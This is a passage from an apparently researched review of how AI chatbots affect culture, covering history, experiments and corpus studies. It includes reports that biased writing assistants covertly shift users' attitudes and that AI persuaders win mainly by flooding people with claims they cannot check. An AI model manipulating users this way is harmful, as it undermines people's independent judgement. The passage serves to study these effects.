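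| | Printing | Broadcasting | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing content | High for the first copy, low for each further one | High for each programme, almost nothing for an extra viewer | Very high to build a model, low for each new answer |
| Number of controllers | Many printers, though often one firm in a city | Usually a few networks or the state | A few companies for the most popular models |
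| Personalisation | Choice between books | Choice between channels | A different answer for each user |
| Two-way exchange | Slow, by letter | Very little | Immediate |
| Learning from users | Sales, and corrections in later editions | Audience figures and letters | Ratings and, in many cases, conversations that developers use in training |
| Speed of adoption | Presses in 30 per cent of European cities within 50 years | Television in 8 per cent of Brazilian homes in 1970 and 81 per cent in 1991 | More than a billion users within four years of ChatGPT's release |

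The adoption figures measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. A household had to buy a television and a city needed a trained printer, while most chatbot users already owned a phone or computer. Mediaset spread within a few years for a similar reason, since Italians already had televisions.

The cost of content affects who can influence culture. La Ferrara and colleagues report that an average Globo novela episode cost around 125,000 dollars, about fifteen times as much as one from its Mexican competitor. Few organisations could afford that, and each story had to suit tens of millions of people. A chatbot can write a story for a single child for almost nothing, but whoever trains the model influences every story it writes, so control is highly concentrated even though the content is very cheap.

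Goebbels had to send the same broadcast to tolerant and antisemitic towns, and it backfired in the tolerant ones. A chatbot might avoid such a backlash because it can adapt its argument to each listener and respond to objections. No historical broadcaster could do this, so experiments are needed to test whether it makes chatbots more persuasive.

Even if researchers find comparable places without chatbots, they will have trouble measuring what chatbots tell people in the places that have them. La Ferrara and colleagues could count the characters' children in 115 novelas because all viewers saw the same programmes, while two neighbours who use the same chatbot may read entirely different text. Chatbot companies' records could supply some of the missing evidence, if the companies kept them and let outsiders see them.

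The feedback from users also has no close equivalent in the broadcasting studies. A network could drop an unpopular novela, but it did not repeat viewers' own opinions back to them as expert advice. The broadcasting studies therefore provide no evidence about the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model.

### Are large models "cultural and social technologies"?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think such comparisons are the best way to understand AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models have more in common with print, television, markets and bureaucracies than with intelligent beings.

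A cultural technology, in their sense, lets people use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and internet search do. A social technology condenses what many people know or want into a summary that others can act on. When a drought raises the price of flour, a baker can respond by using less, even if she doesn't know about the drought. An election condenses millions of opinions into a government. Large models do both, because they summarise an enormous amount of human writing and let people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

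Every such summary leaves something out. Farrell and his co-authors give the example of central banks, which followed a few economic measures and paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. Large models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, so they might make culture more uniform. Developers could also use them to make culture more varied, for example by having models with different perspectives debate one another, or by searching for connections between fields that no single person knows well.

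The broadcasting evidence supports the advice to ask who controls a technology and what it carries. German radio worked against the Nazis and then for them, and Globo's stories seem to have affected births, while SBT's imported ones had no clear effect. The theory is less useful for predicting the size of an effect. According to the article, a new cultural technology, such as Wikipedia, may have limited effects, and nobody yet knows whether AI's will match those of print or markets. The article also does not treat the outcome as fixed, since editors, peer review and libel law moderated the effects of print, and people had to fight for those safeguards.

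The main objection is that some AI systems now do things that no book or television channel could. The article distinguishes agents by their ability to perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models when new evidence arrives, and invent new goals. Its four authors thought in March 2025 that all existing systems were very far from matching people in this, although they saw no reason in principle why a future one couldn't. Companies now sell agents built around language models that can run software, use websites and work on a task for hours. An AI system that writes a proof, sends it to a proof checker, reads the error message and tries again is responding to evidence that was not in its training text, which a library catalogue, one of the article's comparisons, never does.

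The article also claims that larger models and more data won't turn language models into agents. That could be true even though agents now exist, because developers also gave the models tools and outside checks. The model inside such a system may still be a summary of human writing. But people deal with the whole system, and its effects on them depend on what it can do.

An agent can also be part of a cultural technology. If an AI system proves a theorem, the proof affects mathematics only once others read it, trust it and teach it, so journals, teachers and search engines matter as much as before. Human scientists are agents too, and the history of print is still relevant to science.

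In Brinkmann and colleagues' terms, printing and broadcasting mainly changed how culture was transmitted and selected, while people supplied the variation. The history of these technologies is therefore a reasonable guide to a chatbot that passes on existing advice, but a much poorer guide to an AI system that makes discoveries.

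## Experiments on social influence and AI assistance

Historians can study only one course of events, so they can't check whether a hit song would become a hit again if its listeners started over. Experimenters can test this by starting several similar groups from the same point and comparing where they end up. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

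### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

The three researchers built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. It had 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The website randomly assigned each of these people to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

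Downloads were more unequal in every world than among people who chose independently. Different songs also did well in different worlds. To measure this, the researchers compared a song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song got 5 per cent of the downloads in one world, 3 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third, the pairs would differ by 2, 2 and 4 points, or 2.7 on average. That would be a large difference, because the average share in a market of 48 songs is about 2.1 per cent. Some difference would arise by chance even without social influence, so the researchers also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did.

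In the first of the experiment's two versions, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and the songs' success was more unequal and less predictable. Many recommender systems also put popular items first, which gives chance differences in early popularity more influence.

A song's quality, measured by its share of downloads in the independent group, still limited how well or badly it could do. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A repeat experiment with 2,930 people from a different population gave similar results.

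This is direct evidence of path dependence in popular taste. The songs, the starting counts and the kinds of listener were the same in every world, so the differences must have come from what happened during the experiment, as in Pólya's urn. The experiment is weaker evidence that the differences would last. Salganik and colleagues recruited enough people for each world to reach a fairly steady state, but each person took part only once, and nobody checked what they were listening to a year later.

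People within a world appear to agree about which songs are good, so the most popular songs seem like obvious winners in hindsight. Only someone who can see the other seven worlds knows how easily different songs could have won.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Experiments on AI and variety usually have people write something with or without a model's help. In an early example, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

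Access to five AI ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1 per cent and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9.0 per cent. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a separate test of creativity. But the stories also became more alike. A typical story moved 0.7 to 0.9 points closer to the average of the others in its group, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 100. That is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using AI while readers get a narrower choice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, they and their co-authors later found the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

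Convergence can also favour one culture over another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally specific topics with and without suggestions from a Western-centric model. The suggestions saved more effort for the Americans than for the Indians, and the Indian participants adopted more Western writing styles. The two groups converged because the Indians moved towards the Americans, which is a clearer direction of change than a general loss of variety. However, the experiment was small and measured only what people wrote during the session.

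### Where a person enters the process

AI systems now often do most of the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety a person can restore and at which stage. They passed stories along chains with six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Some chains consisted only of people and others only of copies of GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people took one role and the model did everything else. In all, 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories.

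Independent raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35, but the all-AI stories were less diverse. On a scale where 0 means that stories with the same prompt are identical in content, the all-AI stories scored 0.19 and the all-human stories 0.53. For example, two AI chains independently produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

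| Role given to people | Human turns per chain | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 |

People who only reviewed the model's work added almost no variety, because the model mostly didn't follow their advice. People who revised it added the most, partly because no AI stage came afterwards. Their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups (4.54), though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Planners added nearly as much variety as revisers, with one turn instead of two. Drafts by human writers were about as varied as AI drafts based on human plans, but lost more of that variety as the model revised them. A plan determines what happens in a story, and the model's revisions mostly reworded or elaborated on what was already there.

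This result matters for the long run because it separates two kinds of mass use that surveys often count together. Someone who tells a chatbot what to write contributes variety that can survive several rounds of AI editing, while someone who approves what it proposes contributes very little. Still, all four arrangements were less varied than an all-human chain. Li and colleagues used only four prompts and one model, which was already old in 2026, so the gaps may differ in size for newer systems.

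### When AI ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, got the opposite result on variety. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers. They collected the answers in 175 chains of 20, and each person saw a set of earlier ideas before answering. In the control condition, all of these ideas came from people, including the most recent participants in the same chain. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT-3.5, with or without a label saying so.

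People who saw many AI ideas gave answers that were no more creative than the control group's but varied more. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the increase in diversity was 0.31 when the ideas had labels and 0.26 when they didn't. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect.

One possible reason is that people in the control chains, who saw only one another's ideas, gave increasingly similar answers. Diversity in these chains fell by 0.39 points per answer on a 100-point scale, but this decline disappeared when people also saw many AI ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people were settling on a few themes and that the AI ideas interrupted this.

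The two experiments differ in what people would have seen without AI. Doshi and Hauser's control group worked alone, so their stories had no common source, while the writers who used the model shared one. In the brainstorming experiment, people already saw each other's ideas, and the model added more. They also saw the AI ideas passively, as readers of social media often do, instead of asking a model for help with their own text. Whether AI reduces variety in a real community therefore depends on how much its members were already copying one another, and nobody has a good estimate of that for most of culture.

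This also weakens the premise in Zhong and colleagues' model of skill growth that AI always reduces variety. An office that replaces its brainstorming meeting with a chatbot could get more varied ideas, while novelists who used to work alone could produce more similar ideas once they use one. But variety helps later generations only if some of the ideas are worth keeping, and ChatGPT's ideas did not improve people's answers.

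### Opinionated writing assistants

Other experiments test whether AI changes what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that argued for one side. The assistant affected the opinions expressed in the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a later survey shifted too.

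A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant only offered to complete people's sentences, but their attitudes moved towards its position. Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes shifted even when the results included people who rejected the suggestions. She infers that seeing suggestions may be enough to change attitudes. That is possible, but an average that includes those people doesn't show that their own attitudes changed.

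*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how an opinionated assistant can influence writers who aren't gullible. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. For example, if a writer has three reasons to like social media and three to dislike it, an assistant that keeps mentioning the reasons to like it can tilt her essay without telling her anything she disbelieves. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its conclusions apply mainly to assistants with a definite slant.

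People also adopt AI systems' biases in non-political judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and decided whether they were mostly sad or mostly happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in 33 per cent of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Interacting with the system made them more biased. This effect of AI on people is half of the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues model, but a learned bias in judging faces is easier to correct than a belief about society.

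### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough test of AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

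The AI persuaders included several versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. Their human competitors had an incentive to try hard, since the most successful could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
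| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. This result is less hopeful than the one from Go, where players improved after AlphaGo's victory.

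The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

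These results show that an AI system can change the minds of people who start out opposed. Of those who initially disagreed with a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The results don't measure how much chatbots gain from being able to answer objections, because the human persuaders could answer them too.

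In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p. So the advantage extends beyond survey answers to actual donations, although giving away a small bonus is easier than giving away one's own savings.

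Even if each conversation has a large effect, society may not move in any particular direction, since rival campaigns with equally good systems could cancel out much of each other's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the models could then decide the contest by having them refuse to argue for one side. The participants had agreed to a long conversation for a survey, but most people don't spend 14 minutes reading arguments from a political campaign. The number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive its system is.

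### What remains when AI is gone

Nearly all of these measurements took place within minutes. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for a month. All did creative tasks without help on the first day, and half used ChatGPT for the next five days. Everyone then worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30.

The ChatGPT users did much better than the control group while they had access to it, but lost almost all of that advantage afterward. Their ideas, however, remained unusually similar to one another. On day 30, the average similarity of ideas was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 in the control group, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two groups had been almost equal at the start.

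If this result holds up, people lose the benefit of ChatGPT as soon as they stop using it, but their answers remain more similar. That is far from certain. The control group's similarity varied between 0.30 and 0.48 during the five days when the others used ChatGPT, so a gap of 0.06 on one task, thinking of uses for a sponge, is not large. The preprint's text also reports no difference in novelty on day 30, while one of its tables shows a significant one. The experiment is worth repeating with many more people, but this study alone doesn't establish much.

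The longest follow-up in any of these experiments is about ten months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all participants in their persuasion experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
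| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |

About six-sevenths of the AI effect had faded. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations when people made a new decision about four and a half months later. Still, it is remarkable that a single 14-minute chat had any measurable effect on opinions after most of a year. AI persuasion lasted at least as well as human persuasion, although the researchers had some reason to expect it to fade faster, because a flood of claims leaves people little time to think.

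### Passing a discovery on

Researchers use transmission chains, in which each new set of participants learns from the previous one, to test whether people pass on what they learn. Following the same people over time can't show this. Li and colleagues and Ashkinaze and colleagues used chains, but AI remained part of most of them to the end. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, machines took part only at the beginning.

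The 1,155 participants had to find a path of ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid such losses. Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three players in the first generation were machines. They had learned the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, the time people needed for six networks. The other 15 populations had only people.

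Later players saw the scores of some members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They didn't know which members were machines, but 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine. By the last generation, everyone in the mixed populations had learned from a machine, either directly or through a chain of other people.

The strategy reached the last generation in 9 of the 15 mixed populations. In the others, people learned it from the machines but later lost it. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in the mixed populations understood the idea as well as copying the moves, since they could explain in writing that one should accept early losses, although nobody passed these explanations on.

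This experiment comes closer than any other here to showing a lasting cultural change caused by a machine, because the machines were gone and new people had replaced everyone who had learned directly from them. But the researchers chose conditions that make transmission easy. Players saw exact scores, and the better strategy scored much higher. In their computer simulation, machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer. As with Go, the result may not apply to moral views or prose styles, which have no score.

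### Why ten months can't stand in for a century

The persuasion follow-up gives the AI effect at only two points in time, which fit very different patterns of decay. If the effect shrank by the same percentage every month, it lost about 17 per cent a month and would be down to roughly a hundredth of a point after three years. If most of it faded in the first few weeks and the rest became a settled opinion, the 1.9 points left after ten months could still be there in thirty years. That ten-month figure is also uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

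The same problem arises with the network game. All 15 mixed populations had the winning strategy in the first generation of learners, and 9 still had it three generations later. If every population is equally likely to keep the strategy from one generation to the next, that chance is about 84 per cent, and on average fewer than 3 of the 15 would still have it after ten generations. If the strategy was instead firmly established in the nine, all nine would still have it.

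The effect of repeated use is even harder to extrapolate. If someone had a persuasive conversation every month, each one added 12.9 points, and the total faded by 17 per cent between conversations, their agreement would eventually rise by about 74 points on a 100-point scale. This is implausible because most people would reach the end of the scale or get tired of the topic. The effect of one conversation is also weak evidence of what happens when someone asks a chatbot for advice every day for twenty years, which no experiment has tested.

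A laboratory generation also differs from a human one in that it lasts minutes and its members all grew up in the same outside culture, which they return to afterwards. Outside the laboratory, a habit has to survive boredom, changes in fashion, new teachers and new versions of the model. It may also gain support, for example if schools begin to teach it or employers begin to expect it.

Most experiments also change how a few people use AI while everyone else's use stays the same. If most writers used the same model, readers might tire of its style and reward writers who avoided it, or they might get used to it and find everything else badly written. Either response could matter more than the effect on a single writer, and an experiment with a few hundred strangers can't show which would happen.

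A better test would introduce an AI tool in randomly chosen schools, remove it after a few years, and then compare pupils who arrived after its removal with pupils at schools that never had it. Any remaining difference would have to come from what older pupils and teachers passed on. The test would cover only a few cohorts, but it would measure transmission between people in their everyday lives.

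## Changes in language and ideas since chatbots spread

When a whole profession starts using the same few chatbots, its writing can show effects that experiments can't. Scientific papers are especially useful because researchers can search millions of them, many from long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But there is no second scientific community that went without chatbots, so it is hard to tell which changes chatbots caused.

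### Counting excess words

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) found that "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts in 2024 as expected from its trend in 2021 and 2022. The study covered 14.4 million abstracts and compared each word's actual use with the use expected from earlier years, the way epidemiologists estimate how many people a pandemic killed.

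Covid also changed scientists' vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues counted 189 words with unusually high use in 2021 and 382 in the first half of 2024. Nearly all the pandemic words were about the subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, such as "intricate" and "notably". A new disease or discovery would not explain this change in style, so a new writing tool is a much more likely cause.

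Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned such counts into an estimate of how many papers involve AI. Take the word "these", which appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 per cent. Let q be the observed share, p the share among texts written without AI, a the share among AI-assisted texts, and β the proportion of texts that are AI-assisted. Then

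q = (1−β)p + βa, so β = (q−p)/(a−p).

Nobody can observe a, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these", but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible β, which is 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent. If a were only 0.8, β would be 0.17/0.47, or 36 per cent.

To get closer to the true figure, the three researchers counted texts containing at least one word from a long list of words that chatbots favour. Almost every AI-assisted text should contain one of them, so a is close to 1 and the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate. In simulated data with a known answer, this method was off by less than two percentage points.

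| Estimated share with AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

An author who had a chatbot polish one section counts the same here as one who had it write everything. In random 255-word passages, the December figure was 68 per cent for discussion sections but 32 per cent for methods sections.

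The weakest part of the calculation is p, the share of abstracts that would contain the word if people wrote without AI. If scientists had picked up "these" from reading AI-written papers, so that 38 per cent of unassisted abstracts contained it, the minimum would fall from 25 to 19 per cent. If they had begun to avoid the word, the 25 per cent minimum would be too low. The high overall estimate is at least plausible, because over 70 per cent of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for help with writing.

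Other researchers estimate AI use directly by having a chatbot write or edit sample texts. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, Weixin Liang and colleagues used this method to estimate that AI was used in 23 per cent of abstracts in computer science preprints and 9 per cent in the Nature family of journals in September 2024. But two teams that applied it to computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18 and 35 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on which model produces the samples and what instructions it gets.

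### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" became the best-known sign of AI writing, but its popularity didn't last. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases.

| Share of articles containing the word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
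| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, while others continued to spread. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The rate of "delve" rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. The rate of "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years.

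Researchers disagree about why some words became less common. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that words widely associated with chatbots began to decline in preprint abstracts in April 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept spreading. They suspect that people still use chatbots but remove those words. Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing them. Both explanations could be true. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* found far more style words that rose and then fell in preprint abstracts in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier three-year periods.

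AI assistance in scientific writing continued to spread even as the wording typical of one generation of models became less common. While "delve" was declining at MDPI, the estimated share of AI-assisted biomedical papers rose from 52 to 77 per cent, so the word's decline does not show that scientists went back to writing as they used to.

"Delve" was also unusually easy to give up. No one had spent years learning to use it, as typists had with QWERTY, nothing else in a paper depended on it, and people could spot it. A general drift towards longer words and denser sentences may be harder to reverse, even if readers dislike it, because an author can't remove it by deleting one telltale word.

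### Do people talk like chatbots?

The word "delve" in a scientist's paper may have come from a chatbot, so unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted the word themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts for words associated with chatbots. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 episodes, which the researchers selected with software that distinguishes spontaneous conversation from scripted speech.

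The researchers compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a "synthetic control", a mix of words that it neither favours nor avoids. They weighted the mix to match the word's frequency over time before ChatGPT's release. If the two frequencies diverge after the release, ChatGPT is a likely cause.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, though the education figure could be chance, and did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Repeating the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates showed no such rise.

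They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects, the chatbot consistently used one of two names, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, but not whether they keep using them for more than a few minutes.

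In the podcasts, use of "delve" later fell below its control, by 15 per cent in science and technology and by 35 per cent in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. If the word had merely gone out of fashion, its use should have returned to its earlier level. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it sounded like AI. But newer GPT models also use "delve" less than people do, so speakers may instead have kept imitating chatbots. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls.

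"Underscore" is an exception. It became far more common in written articles but less common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release. What people publish can therefore change a lot without changing how they talk, and much of the change in writing might disappear if they stopped using AI to write.

The podcast study has limits too. Hosts and guests are not typical speakers, the data are only in English, and ChatGPT may also have affected some of the comparison words.

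### Are people's ideas becoming less varied?

Words are easy to count, but a loss of variety in ideas would matter more. Qiu and colleagues, whose model of a human-AI feedback loop predicts such a loss, looked for it in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. The conversations were recorded over about a year on a website with free access. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

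They then had a language model extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and sorted these into a tree, in which small clusters of closely related concepts join into larger ones. "Prayer" and "fasting" might share a small cluster about religious practice, while "prayer" and "income tax" might share only a huge one. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and S is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, diversity is

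D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T.

If T is a million and every pair shares only the whole tree, T/S is 1 and D is 1. D falls to 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts, and to 0 if all the concepts are identical.

The formula weights repetition heavily. If 99 per cent of pairs are completely unrelated and 1 per cent are identical, the average of T/S is about 10,000 and D is only 0.33. A few users who repeatedly ask about the same thing could therefore lower the score considerably, even if everyone else's questions stayed as varied as before.

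The main tests used only "value-laden" concepts, the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity over the year gave a mixed picture:

| Concepts in users' messages | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | Diversity fell | Diversity rose |
| All | Diversity fell | Diversity fell |

All four trends were statistically significant. The rise among GPT-3.5-turbo users would be hard to explain if talking to chatbots generally narrowed people's ideas about values.

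A second test checked whether the trend in diversity changed slope when the website switched to a new version of a model, for example from falling by 0.001 a month to falling by 0.003. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three updates with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. At the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, however, none of the three other measures of value-laden diversity showed a significant downward change, and the estimate for one was upward.

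Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users to see whether each person's messages became less varied after updates. They tested this with six combinations of measure and data. All six estimates showed a decline in variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure's result was not one of them (p = 0.07). The six results come from largely the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

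### Changing users and changing tasks

Diversity on a website can fall without anyone's ideas changing. If many students arrive during exam season and ask about the same set texts, conversations become less varied overall. People may also have moved some kinds of work between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which Qiu and colleagues consider a partial explanation for the difference between the two models. The GPT-4 data also has a gap of about four months.

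Following the same people over time accounts for changes in who uses chatbots, but not for changes in what they use them for. Suppose a minister asks a chatbot about abortion, tax and Buddhism in the spring. In the summer, an update makes the model better at long documents, and she has it help with twelve sermons on forgiveness. Her messages are now much less varied, though her beliefs haven't changed.

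This also weakens the test for a change of slope. A new version has new abilities as well as new training data, so people may start using it for different things on the day of the switch. Even if the update caused the fall in diversity, it could have done so for reasons other than the one the feedback-loop theory requires, which is that the model had learned from its users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

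A chatbot company could test this better by randomly giving users one of two equally capable versions, only one of which had learned from recent conversations. It could then ask the users what they believed.

### The case that AI makes people think alike

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that AI is reducing variety in how people write, what they believe and how they reason. Language models learn to predict likely words, which favours common expressions over rare ones. Training on human preferences tends to narrow their style further, and feedback between people and AI then reinforces the effect.

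The three researchers argue that this convergence would move people everywhere towards the norms of wealthy, English-speaking societies, because the training data contain far more from those societies than from others. AI-written college application essays, for example, resemble those of affluent applicants and differ less from one another than human essays do. The researchers also worry that models trained to reason in explicit steps will discourage intuitive or associative thinking.

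Much of their evidence concerns what models write, which doesn't establish how models affect the people who use them. They do cite a study by Sourati and others that found that stylistic variety had declined in scientific writing and on Reddit. In the CHI papers, by contrast, the vocabulary within a typical paper became about 19 per cent more varied on one measure between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, and sentence lengths varied as much as before.

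Papers could become more alike even if each one has a varied vocabulary, because every author could be using the same large vocabulary. Kosch and colleagues tested this more directly by counting four-word phrases that appeared in more than one of 25 randomly chosen papers. The share of such phrases was about a tenth higher from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous decade, but it began to rise before authors had chatbots and fell back in 2026.

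Biomedical papers from different countries have become more alike in vocabulary. In 2022, 92 per cent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from a fixed list of words that chatbots use especially often, compared with 79 per cent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96 and 95 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute this to AI, which they estimate authors used in 37 per cent of papers from English-speaking countries and 72 per cent of the others. This convergence fits Sourati and colleagues' argument. But scientists in other countries already had to publish in English, and a chatbot that helps a Korean scientist write it fluently may let more people contribute ideas even as their prose becomes more alike.

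Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players began to play more novel moves after AlphaGo, which seems to contradict the claim that using a powerful AI system always makes people more conventional.

However, Go is only a weak test of Sourati and colleagues' argument about homogenisation. A move is novel if earlier players didn't make it, while homogenisation is about how much today's players differ from one another. If a hundred professionals all copied the same new opening from a program, their play would be both novel and uniform. Testing for homogenisation would require comparing games played in the same year. Go programs also improve largely by playing against themselves, so they can discover strong moves that people rarely make, whereas Sourati and colleagues are concerned about models that imitate common human writing.

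### Before-and-after data without an unexposed group

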